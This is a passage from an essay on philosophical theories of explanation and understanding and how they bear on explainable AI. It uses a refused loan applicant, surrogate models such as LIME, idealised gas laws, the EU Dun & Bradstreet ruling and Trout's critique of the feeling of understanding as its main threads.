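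Bas van Fraassen's theory, from his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, is about the answer rather than the act of explaining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a why-question asks why one thing is so rather than any of a set of alternatives, and takes for granted what sort of fact would be relevant. We can write the question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. For the applicant, P is that the model refused her, X is the set containing refusal and approval, and R is the relation that an answer must have to P and X, such as being a factor in the decision. Someone who answers "because A" asserts that P is true and the alternatives are not, that A is true, and that A stands in relation R to P and X. "Your postcode is on our list" meets these conditions. If she had wanted the lender's motive, R would be different, and the right answer might be that loans in her area have lost money.

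Van Fraassen thought this also dealt with the flagpole. In his story, a man built a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, because he had once declared his love there. If someone asks why the tower is so high, the shadow seems a good answer. A causal theorist will reply that the man's wish for a shadow came before the tower and caused its height, so the direction of explanation has not changed.

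Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection in 1987, which is that van Fraassen sets no limits on R. If R can be astrological influence, then true statements about the positions of the planets can explain why a president died on a particular day.

Neither Achinstein nor van Fraassen treats the feeling of understanding as sufficient for explanation. Achinstein requires the speaker to intend that the audience will gain knowledge. Van Fraassen doesn't require any state of mind in the listener, so his view is only partly psychological. On his view, as on the causal account, the audience's interests determine which question is being asked but not its answer.

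### What produces understanding in the normal case

In *Functional Explaining* (2014), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that explanations are the sorts of things that bring about understanding, in the right circumstances and in the right way. He defines them by their function, as we might define a heart as an organ for pumping blood. An explanation that nobody has read can still be an explanation, just as a heart that has stopped is still a heart. Wilkenfeld takes his notion of the "normal" case from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. It is the case in which things go as they are supposed to, which need not be the usual one.

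An attempt to explain can therefore fail without any fault in the explanation. Wilkenfeld says the listener may have conflicting beliefs, or the explanation may require too much computation. He accepts that this makes the notion permissive, since some explanations will be useful only in very narrow contexts. A printout of the model's weights might count as an explanation for a being with a vast memory, but not for the applicant.

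Wilkenfeld distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. In related work, he treats understanding as having a mental representation that one can manipulate in useful ways, which makes it an ability. He thinks philosophers overlooked his simple theory for decades because theories of understanding were so undeveloped that defining explanation in terms of understanding seemed to reduce explanation to a feeling.

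The theory is attractive partly because it covers mathematics, where the causal account had to be stretched. For example, we can prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by showing that the formula n(n+1)/2 works for 1, and that whenever it works for a number it also works for the next. Or we can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both proofs are sound, but many people would say that only the second shows why the total is 5,050. Wilkenfeld suggests that explanatory proofs are the ones that produce this kind of insight, and *Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2019) develops the suggestion with a basic model of human memory and thought.

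Wilkenfeld also thinks his theory improves on Achinstein's, which depends on the speaker's intentions. A speaker with strange beliefs about what makes people understand could sincerely try to explain the loan refusal by reciting the alphabet. On Wilkenfeld's theory, this would not be an explanation, because it is not the sort of thing that produces understanding of the refusal.

But explanations have many effects, and Lombrozo points out that a functional theory has to say which of them is the function. The explanation that persuades people best may not be the one that most helps them predict. Waskan's results also pose a problem for Wilkenfeld's theory, on which being fit to produce understanding should be enough to make something an explanation. Waskan's participants treated a model that people might understand one day much like a model that nobody ever would.

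Bradford Skow makes a more general objection in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, arguing that we cannot use the slogan "explanation is that which produces understanding" to judge theories of explanation. The slogan might mean that anyone who knows the answer to a why-question understands why, but this is false. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) gives the example of a beginner in physics who memorises the law of refraction, the conditions for a rainbow and the fact that a rainbow follows, but still does not understand why it follows. The slogan might instead mean that telling people the answer always makes them understand. But that is a claim about acts of telling, and a theory of explanation is meant only to specify what counts as an answer.

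Wilkenfeld can partly avoid this dilemma, since he says only that explanations produce understanding when things go as they should. But his claim does not help much in deciding whether "low income" or "postcode" explains the refusal. We would first have to know what understanding the refusal involves, and that presumably includes correctly identifying what the refusal depended on.

### Skill in using a theory

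Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. Their test is whether scientists in that context can recognise the theory's characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* quotes this test from de Regt's later book.

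For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, provided the explanation also meets basic scientific standards such as agreement with the evidence and consistency. For example, the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules is intelligible to someone who can see, without working out any numbers, why heating a gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

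Intelligibility is therefore a relation between a theory and the people who use it. De Regt (2018) argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that theories are intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it absurd that the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, but later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it easily. The people in Salmon's example who could not picture curved space-time were perhaps in the same position as Newton's contemporaries, and on this view they lacked training.

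De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is not truth but intelligibility, which allows scientists to gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. A feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligibility in this sense.

Newman objects that de Regt asks too much. He imagines someone who knows that a plane stays up because air moves faster over the wing than under it, and faster air exerts less pressure, so the higher pressure below supports the plane. This person can follow the argument but is very bad at deriving anything for himself. Newman thinks this person still understands why the plane stays up. De Regt could reply that his test requires only a sense of what would follow, not calculation. If the man has no idea what would happen to the plane as it slowed down, he probably does not understand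 much.

### From social science to explainable AI

These ideas reached AI research largely through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017). Miller criticized most researchers in the field for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thought that their expertise on the models left them badly placed to judge what would help anybody else, and he and his colleagues had called this "the inmates running the asylum". Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other.

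He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number, and certain biases influence their choice. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explaining is also social, since people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, it should answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It need not mention the eyes, although spiders and beetles differ in those too. If the user asks why it labelled another picture a bee and not a fly, the number of legs doesn't help, because both have six. The program could instead point out that a bee has four wings and a fly has two.

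None of this conflicts with the causal account. Miller quotes Lewis's definition of explanation and describes explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of decisions. His findings concern which true causes to mention. But they could mislead a designer who treated them as the whole standard, because the reasons people prefer to hear may not be among the causes. "Low income", for example, is short, familiar and free of statistics, so people may prefer it as an explanation even if income did not affect the decision.

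Later researchers have tried to say more exactly what kind of understanding an explanation should produce. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One example is a short program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles on a wall. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness can correct the grammar. Researchers can check all of these by setting tasks, but not by only asking users how satisfied they are.

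### Páez's argument for understanding without explanation

Most of these writers assume that an explanation and the understanding of a model go together. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that for opaque models we may have to seek understanding without explanation in the traditional sense. His main argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation in the traditional sense has to be true. Otherwise we would have to say that phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, explained fire.
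2. To give a true explanation of something, we need access to its inner workings, or to everything that made it more or less probable.
3. With opaque models we do not have that access. Chance plays a part in their training, they may contain millions of interdependent values, and we cannot trace a particular success or failure to a particular path through the layers. We can truly describe a model's general design, but that does not explain any one decision.
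4. Understanding does not require everything we rely on to be true. An underground map distorts distances and still helps people to understand the network. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although that physics is strictly speaking false.
5. Researchers should therefore aim at understanding, and the best means is a surrogate model.

Páez adds that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never become a computer scientist, so what helps them understand it depends on what they already know and how much time they have. He also doubts that explanations automatically create trust, since two people with the same information can reasonably differ about relying on a model if one has more to lose.

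But he wants an explanation to give "objective understanding" of the model, including some grasp of how its parts depend on one another, and not merely to satisfy the user. The surrogate should be as faithful as possible, with full disclosure of where it breaks down. He even rejects the theories of Achinstein and van Fraassen because he thinks they leave explanation without any objectivity.

For the same reason, Páez objects to methods such as LIME, which do not examine the model's inner workings. He compares relying on them to trusting an oracle. The patterns these methods find may not hold for new data, and if the model does harm, a record of its past accuracy will not show who is to blame. He also thinks that a user who changes inputs and watches the results is not really reasoning about what would have happened, because that takes theoretical knowledge of how the model works.

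The third step is the weakest. We can explain what the finished model does despite the role of chance in training, since a typical lending model gives the same answer every time it receives the same form. Changing the applicant's postcode showed what her refusal depended on, and we didn't have to trace any path through the layers. On Woodward's account, that is the beginning of a causal explanation. Páez is right that one such test tells us little about other applicants, but the applicant asked about her own form. His argument works better for questions about a model's general behaviour, and for models whose inputs are thousands of pixels, none of which means anything on its own.

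### An explanation that satisfies its believers

If explanations succeed by producing understanding, a conspiracy theory might seem an excellent explanation. Suppose the applicant's brother believes that a secret group of bankers is punishing their town for a protest. The theory accounts for the refusals his sister and her neighbours received and for the closing of the factory, and he feels he has never understood anything so well. He can even use it to predict that the lender will refuse the next applicant from the street.

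Brewer and his colleagues have to accept that the brother has an explanation, but they can add that it is a poor one, since people also judge explanations by accuracy and simplicity. The brother thinks his theory is accurate and simple, so this reply works only if he can be wrong about that, and his feelings do not determine whether he is. Gopnik can say that the brother's "aha" has come without the discovery it evolved to reward. That is a reason to distrust the feeling, but by her definition he still has what people usually think of as explanation.

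For Achinstein, the brother performs an act of explaining when he tells his sister the theory, because he intends her to understand, but this does not make his answer correct. Van Fraassen can reject "because the bankers are punishing us" as an answer because it is false. He has more trouble if the brother says only true things. The town did hold a protest, and if protests count as relevant to loans in the brother's question, nothing in van Fraassen's formal definition rules out the protest as an answer. To exclude it, van Fraassen would have to use our best science to determine what is relevant, which would reduce the audience's role.

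Wilkenfeld replies more neatly that a false theory can be an explanation in a weak sense, though a bad one, if it would have produced understanding had it been true. But someone who presents it has not explained anything. This reply depends on his view that understanding must fit the facts in some way, rather than being only a feeling.

De Regt would ask whether the theory fits the evidence. The brother expects the bankers to pursue anyone who joined the protest, so he predicts that his sister will be refused wherever she lives. When she moves across the river and the lender approves her, that is evidence against his theory. He could save it by supposing that the bankers punish addresses and not people. If the postcodes he thought they were punishing matched the lender's list exactly, he would predict every decision correctly, and nothing in the model's behaviour would count against him.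 De Regt would need other evidence, such as the lender's records of how it chose the postcodes, to show that the brother is wrong about why they are on the list.

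## How accurate an understandable explanation must be

The bankers' conspiracy is false even though it is easy to use, and the applicant can't use the printout of the weights, although it is true. Many philosophers conclude that a good explanation has to be both accurate and intelligible. They disagree about how much accuracy an explanation can lose for the sake of intelligibility.

### Two dimensions of understanding

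Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, treats accuracy and intelligibility as separate dimensions of understanding. A person's understanding is accurate to the extent that the world resembles her picture of it, so approximate truths and maps can count as accurate. It is intelligible to the extent that it lets her do things or draw good inferences. More of either makes her understanding better, other things being equal.

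How much intelligibility and accuracy each count depends on the context. Wilkenfeld thinks intelligibility matters most for someone building a bridge, though the builder would understand the bridge still better if she also had the basic physics right. Accuracy matters more for someone writing a textbook of theoretical physics. He compares this to choosing food for both flavour and nutrition.

He argues against de Regt, who measures understanding by skill, that accuracy should be kept as a separate dimension. When Copernicus first proposed that the earth goes round the sun, his system predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred system. If understanding is a matter of what people can do with a theory, then Ptolemy's followers understood better than the Copernicans why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. One could reply that the Copernican system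 was simpler and so easier to use, but ease of use comes with practice, and Ptolemy's followers had plenty of it. In any case, making predictions easy to derive is not a merit in a theory if the predictions are wrong.

Wilkenfeld also imagines a world in which diviners foretell the future from the livers of dead animals. They have laws (the gods enlarge livers before a tragedy), professional standards and a newspaper column that always correctly predicts where Venus will appear. They are right purely by chance. These diviners are as skilled as any astronomer, yet they seem to understand very little about Venus. Wilkenfeld accepts that some readers will distrust their intuitions about so strange a world, and is content for those readers to rely on the example of Ptolemy instead.

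The Ptolemy example shows that successful prediction is not enough for understanding, but it is less clear that it counts against every account of understanding as an ability. A Copernican could have said correctly, at least in outline, how the planets would appear to move if the earth stood still, and a follower of Ptolemy could not. Nobody in the sixteenth century could test such answers, but they are still answers to what-if questions. If the ability includes answering questions like these, accuracy and ability go together much more often than Wilkenfeld's examples suggest.

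### What the ideal gas law leaves out

Scientists often put falsehoods into their models on purpose. Philosophers call these idealisations, and a common example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n and its temperature T, where R is a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic balls that take up almost no space and do not attract one another, but "there are no such molecules", as the philosopher Catherine Elgin remarks.

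The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, but the resulting error is usually small. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre tank at 27°C, the law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar, which is about the pressure of ordinary air. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and attraction, gives 0.994 bar. But if we compress the same gas into a quarter of a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 62.

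Suppose someone asks why the pressure doubles when we halve the volume of the large tank. A good answer, based on the ideal gas law, is that the same molecules now hit each patch of wall twice as often. Taking attraction between molecules into account would only change "doubles" to "rises 1.99 times". If we instead compress the gas from half a litre to a quarter, the pressure rises only about 1.55 times, and we have to mention attraction to explain why it falls so far short of doubling. The law can't explain why steam turns into water at all, because molecules that didn't attract one another would never form a liquid.

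### Whether understanding needs truth

Idealisations seem to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks that understanding requires truth, as de Regt argues in the paper subtitled "truth or dare". Scientists often gain understanding from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. So either understanding does not require truth, or in many cases, perhaps all, scientists lack understanding. De Regt prefers the first option, which he can choose because he regards understanding as a skill. Someone who regards it as a kind of knowledge has to say that it requires truth.

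Wilkenfeld reviews de Regt's examples. Economists assume that people act rationally to get as much as they can of what they want. Everyone knows this is false, yet it would be odd to say that economics provides no understanding of markets. Biologists study evolution in fruit flies, but the traits that make the flies convenient to study also make them unrepresentative of other species. Newton seems to have understood the tides with a theory that later proved false. De Regt accepts that, on this view, chemists who believed in phlogiston may have understood something about burning, but he adds that their understanding would not be more useful than a modern chemist's in any context.

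Elgin, whose book on the subject is called *True Enough*, also denies that understanding consists in possessing truths. But in a 2007 passage that Wilkenfeld quotes, she writes that "understanding somehow answers to the facts", and that the question is how it does so.

Hempel required every premise of an explanation to be true. Kareem Khalifa and other philosophers hold that understanding why something is so means knowing an explanation of it, and nobody can know what is false. Michael Strevens, whom Wilkenfeld takes as the leading modern example of this approach, also judges understanding by its accuracy, without considering what people can do with it.

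These philosophers still have to account for the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that molecules do not attract each other. Strevens treats the falsehood as a kind of signal, which other writers call "flagging". Competent readers know that molecules attract each other, so a physicist who sets the attraction to zero is telling them that it makes no important difference to the pressure, which is true so long as the gas is thin enough.

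Elgin agrees that idealisations can show what does not matter. So in the gas example, the two sides disagree mainly about whether the false statement is part of what the physicist understands. Neither side would consider the false statement harmless if the attraction did matter.

Models of vampire bats are a harder case for Strevens. A bat that fails to find blood one night may get some from a bat that succeeded, and biologists wanted to know how this sharing could evolve. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson modelled it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false about things that do make a difference, since a useful trait can die out by chance in a small colony. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues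 that modellers need such falsehoods to isolate the pattern that interests them.

Someone who holds that explanations must be true can reply that the model explains why sharing pays in the long run, which does not depend on the size of the colony. It does not explain why sharing spread in one colony and not in another. This reply keeps the requirement of truth but weakens it, since an explanation has to be true only about whatever matters to a particular question, and we cannot tell what that is until someone asks the question.

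### Surrogates as idealised models

The same dispute has arisen over explanations of opaque models. Critics such as Rudin object that a surrogate works differently from the model it imitates and sometimes disagrees with it, so it can mislead people about why the model did what it did. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about AI in health care in 2021, called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection roughly as follows:

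1. The surrogate does not calculate the same function as the original model.
2. The surrogate does not match the original model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore explanations that use surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases. His main example is LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's decisions on altered copies of the application, giving most weight to the copies most like the original. Fleisher thinks this formula has three advantages that idealised scientific models also have. It is simple enough to work out on paper, it gives unimportant inputs a value of zero, showing that they make no difference,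 and it concentrates on small changes to the application, the kind an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures. LIME's linear formula misrepresented how the program worked, but it was good enough to reveal this mistake.

Fleisher treats the three advantages as evidence, though not proof, that a misrepresentation is an idealisation and not just a mistake. He also expects the surrogate to predict well. But the £25,000 rule is simple, treats the postcode as irrelevant and predicts well, yet it is wrong about the refusal. LIME would probably have avoided this error because it experiments on the model, and so would have changed the income and the postcode separately. Experimenting on the model is not one of the three advantages.

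Whether a simplification is clearly flagged also depends on the reader. A physicist knows that real molecules attract each other, so she recognises a zero for that attraction as a simplification. A loan applicant who sees a zero beside "savings" cannot tell whether savings never matter to this lender or whether the software has left out an effect that a larger change in savings would reveal.

Another difficulty is that the third step includes the word "probably," so one counterexample does not refute it. The gas law shows that an explanation with both faults can provide understanding, but not that such explanations usually do. Fleisher concedes that popular methods often give different answers about which inputs mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare at present. The third step could therefore be true of current tools. Fleisher concludes only that there is no objection in principle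 to such methods, and his argument supports that.

Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by using models that people can follow, such as short decision trees. She argues that such models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use them when this is true. The disagreement is about tasks such as recognising images, where many developers believe opaque networks are considerably more accurate. A lender that refuses people by checking their postcodes against a list cannot appeal to greater accuracy, because its method is already simple.

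### A straight line that is right nearby

Suppose another lender's model works out a score from income and card debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

score = 16 + 2 × income − 3 × debt, with any income above 30 counted as 30.

An applicant who earns £26,000 and owes £6,000 scores 16 + 52 − 18 = 50, so the model refuses her. The staff do not know the formula. Their software tries incomes between £24,000 and £28,000, along with slightly different debts, and finds that a straight-line surrogate fits every result perfectly. The surrogate is the same formula without the ceiling on income. If her debt stays at £6,000, the two compare as follows:

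| Income | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | 46 | 46 |
| £26,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £28,000 | 54 | 54 |
| £30,000 | 58 | 58 |
| £31,000 | 58 | 60 |
| £35,000 | 58 | 68 |

According to the surrogate, she would get the loan if she earned £5,000 more, but the model would refuse her at any salary. If she had paid off £4,000 of her debt, she would have scored 62 and got the loan.

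The surrogate still gives correct answers to some questions. If she asks why she scored 50 and not 54, it is correct to say that another £2,000 of income would have made up the difference, because the ceiling has no bearing on that question. The ceiling also doesn't matter for her neighbour, who also earns £26,000 but owes only £5,000. The surrogate correctly gives £29,500 as the income he needs.

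A simplification is harmless if it leaves out only details that don't affect the answer to the question asked. We can check by restoring the missing detail and seeing whether the answer changes. When we restore the ceiling, the neighbour's answer is still £29,500, but the applicant's changes from £31,000 to "no salary is high enough". By the same test, we can ignore the attraction between molecules in a large tank but not in a small one.

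The surrogate misled the applicant even though it matched the model in every case the software tested. The staff missed the ceiling because the surrogate concentrated on small changes, which Fleisher counts as an advantage. Fleisher compares people who rely on such surrogates to scientists, who also know bats and climates only through imperfect models. But the lender is in a better position than the scientists, because it can enter £31,000 in the form and check the result.

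A short explanation can also be exact. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe "abductive" explanations. Each is a minimal set of facts, found using logic, that guarantees the model's output. For this applicant, the set contains one fact, that she owes £6,000. With that debt, the model refuses her whatever she earns. This explanation is exactly true and easy to understand, and it would stop her from taking a second job to raise her income, but she could not learn from it how much of the debt she has to repay.

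### Doing without a faithful explanation underneath

Many writers on explainable AI accept that a simple explanation will be incomplete, but want experts to have a fuller and more faithful one to consult. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that this is often unnecessary when the purpose is to judge whether a decision was justified. For the most complex models, nobody could follow the fuller explanation anyway.

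Zerilli puts human beings in the same class of complex systems as deep networks. When people explain official decisions, they talk about beliefs and desires. They might say that a judge gave an offender a light sentence because she believed he was sorry and wanted to help him reform. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour the "intentional stance". He points out that we can also predict a chess computer's moves fairly well by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits. Zerilli argues that an explanation with roughly this structure is often sufficient, provided it also enables people to track the system's behaviour.

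How strict Zerilli's condition is depends on what tracking involves. "The lender wants to avoid bad debts and believes that people earning under £25,000 are bad risks" has the right structure and fits most of the first lender's past decisions. But a regulator who accepted it would consider whether £25,000 was a fair threshold, when she ought to be asking about postcodes. If tracking also requires the explanation to be right about what the model would do with altered applications, this one fails. Zerilli's condition would then require much of the faithfulness that the critics were asking for. It would mainly give up completeness, which is much easier to give up because the applicant never needed the whole printout.

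### What a refused customer must be told

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to consider both demands in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment of her credit by Dun & Bradstreet. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

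When the customer, CK, tried to have that ruling enforced, the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice whether the company had to give her the information she would need to retrace the result in her own case. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Vienna court itself thought she should receive the formula.

According to the official summary of its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step. The company cannot refuse on the ground that the process is too complicated to explain.

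"Low income" would fail this standard because the first lender did not apply it, and the printout would fail because it is not intelligible. The standard requires more than the American rules, under which a lender can name a factor without saying how it counted. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to Woodward's test. A lender therefore could not safely copy its answer from a surrogate like the straight line. The statement "You would have needed to earn £5,000 more" is false, even though it is intelligible and the kind of statement the Court had in mind.

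*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good. If so, even an accurate account of how the company calculated the score would not by itself explain why the operator turned her down.

According to the Court, the explanation is meant to let people exercise their rights, including the right to challenge the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point, citing the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who argued in 2017 that naming the right factors is not a meaningful explanation unless it helps the person challenge the decision. But that person may also need to check whether the explanation is accurate, and a short, simple one gives her little to check it with. If the company says that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or supervisory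 authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

An article on the *Dun & Bradstreet* case calls the judgment "a pyrrhic victory for contestation" for this reason. It argues that by excluding in-depth technical information and adding a burdensome balancing procedure, the Court both strengthened and weakened people's ability to assess these systems for themselves. The explanation "£5,000 more" would not show the applicant with £6,000 of debt that the lender's model has a ceiling. To learn that, she would have to get the raise and apply again, or persuade a court or regulator to test the model.

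## The dispute over whether feeling that one understands is evidence of understanding

A loan applicant who cannot test the lender's explanation may still find it right or puzzling, and if it seems right, she will probably stop asking questions. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence of understanding such a reaction provides. Linda Zagzebski has claimed that people always know when they understand something. J. D. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding has misled people so often that we should stop treating it as a sign of truth.

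### Trout's case against the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) observes that although theories of explanation can be very technical, in practice both scientists and laypeople accept an explanation when it feels right. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared trying out a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout adds that the feeling relieves the discomfort of not knowing, and that people often stop looking once they have it. The feeling therefore affects what people believe and how long they search, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth.

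He then argues that the feeling has accompanied many false theories. Ptolemy was sure that the earth stood at the centre of the universe, because otherwise the regular lengthening and shortening of the days would make no sense. He also thought it pointless to ask why heavy things fall towards the centre, since the earth's position was so well established. Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile. The alchemist Paracelsus said he had a universal medicine that had cured leprosy, dropsy and cancer.

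We don't have much direct evidence of what these people felt. Trout infers it from how confidently they wrote, and describes Galen as satisfied with his diagnosis. The inference is plausible, but the same kind of evidence shows that the feeling has accompanied true theories too. Darwin called the explanation of species by natural selection "so satisfactory", and the physicist Jean Perrin was close to certain that molecules existed because such different ways of measuring them agreed. Trout mentions both cases, but still thinks that people have had more counterfeit experiences of understanding than genuine ones. He doesn't try to count them.

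People can also learn without feeling that they understand. In experiments that Trout describes, participants spent several days listening to words spoken by various people. Later they identified words faster and more accurately when they already knew the speaker's voice, although they thought they had been learning only the words. Trout counts this sensitivity as a form of understanding, but recognising a voice doesn't answer any question about why something is so.

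Trout argues that the feeling of understanding comes, in many cases, from two biases that psychologists had studied for decades, hindsight and overconfidence.

### The studies of hindsight and overconfidence

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 per cent of participants showed this bias.

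Trout thinks hindsight matters because we usually explain things after they have happened. Once we know the outcome, we can pick out earlier events that led to it, and it then seems inevitable. For example, investigators may find that a plane crashed after a tired crew misheard an instruction in bad weather, and the crash then seems to make sense. But the psychologist Robyn Dawes points out that crews are often tired, bad weather is common and people often mishear each other, so a list of these factors would not have helped anyone predict the crash.

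The investigators may still be right that tiredness helped to cause the crash, even though most tired crews land safely. Hindsight distorts people's idea of how much they could have known beforehand, which gives us more reason to distrust the thought "I could have told you that" than to distrust the explanation.

The evidence on overconfidence comes from a 1977 study in which Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which causes of death were most frequent in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were right. People who give odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99 per cent of the time, but at those odds they were right only 73 per cent of the time. Even at odds of between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Other researchers have found physicists, economists and demographers overconfident about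 questions in their own fields.

Trout's other example is the job interview. Simple statistical formulas that ignore interviews predict applicants' performance more accurately than hiring and admissions officers who have interviewed them. Unstructured interviews even make the officers' own predictions worse. The officers feel that they understand the applicant after an interview, and according to Trout they keep interviewing partly because they trust this feeling more than the research.

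These results show that people are too confident, but not that their confidence is worthless. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. In the figures Trout gives from the 1977 study, people who claimed the most extreme odds were right more often than those who claimed 100 to 1. Trout himself says that the feeling of understanding could count as a reason to believe an explanation only if it was at least positively correlated with accuracy, as confidence was in these figures.

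### Whether the studies are about explanation at all

Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no study of how people judge explanations. Participants in the Nixon study estimated whether events would happen, and those in the 1977 study answered factual questions, but none of them had to explain why something was so. Trout needs a further premise to apply these results to explanations. He says there is no reason to think that answers to why-questions escape the bias, but he gives no evidence for this.

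Ylikoski also doubts that there is a general bias towards overconfidence. Trout had written that counterexamples were hard to produce. But in 2000 the psychologists Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson criticised the research on theoretical and methodological grounds, concentrating on what they called the hard-easy effect. People tend to look overconfident when questions are hard, and much less overconfident, or even underconfident, when questions are easy. If so, the amount of overconfidence a study finds depends partly on which questions the experimenters choose.

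Ylikoski objects that Trout reached a drastic conclusion from the wrong studies, but he isn't defending the feeling. He thinks experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who did ask people how things work, provide the evidence Trout lacked. He even says Trout wants to give up the notion of understanding, which is not quite fair. Trout wants to stop using the feeling as a cue, and says understanding must consist in something else.

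Ylikoski also raises a problem that would remain even if people were not generally overconfident. Psychologists have found that people consider an event more probable once they have a story that explains it. Ylikoski suggests that people may also think a hypothesis gives them understanding because they are already confident that it is true. The applicant had half expected the lender to refuse her because of her income. If "low income" felt right because it matched that expectation, she would be counting the same belief twice by treating the feeling as extra evidence for it.

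### What Trout concludes

Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that only the truth or accuracy of an explanation makes the feeling "a valid cue to genuine understanding". He thereby concedes that the feeling can be a valid cue when the theory behind it is accurate. He also writes that people's judgements of their own accuracy are systematically correct only when they have a good theory or model of what they are judging. But he suspects that the theory alone explains why those judgements are correct, since "there is no substitute for simply being (approximately) right".

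How much Trout concedes depends on what has to be accurate. If it is the explanation the person is judging, he concedes nothing useful. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is correct whenever the tank is full, but a driver can't learn anything from it. If it is the rest of what the person knows, he concedes a lot. An experienced mechanic who hears an engine squeal may feel sure that a belt is slipping before she has checked it, and because she knows a lot about engines, her feeling is some evidence that she is right. Trout's abstract suggests the first reading, and his remarks about having a good theory of the process suggest the second.

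Trout thinks explanations are valuable because they tend to lead to more accurate theories, which can happen without any one person feeling that they understand. Just as a person can gain knowledge by sight while knowing nothing about how her eyes work, he argues, a scientific community can have an explanation that no single member fully grasps. He also points out that lacking the feeling can do harm, because people may be reluctant to accept a true claim that they don't understand.

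### How reliable the feeling could be

The feeling's reliability depends on how often it accompanies accurate explanations and how often inaccurate ones. Nobody has these numbers for explanations in general, so the ones here are invented. Suppose someone considers 1,000 explanations, half of them accurate, and feels that she understands 80 per cent of the accurate ones and 40 per cent of the inaccurate ones.

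| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels right | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Does not feel right | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

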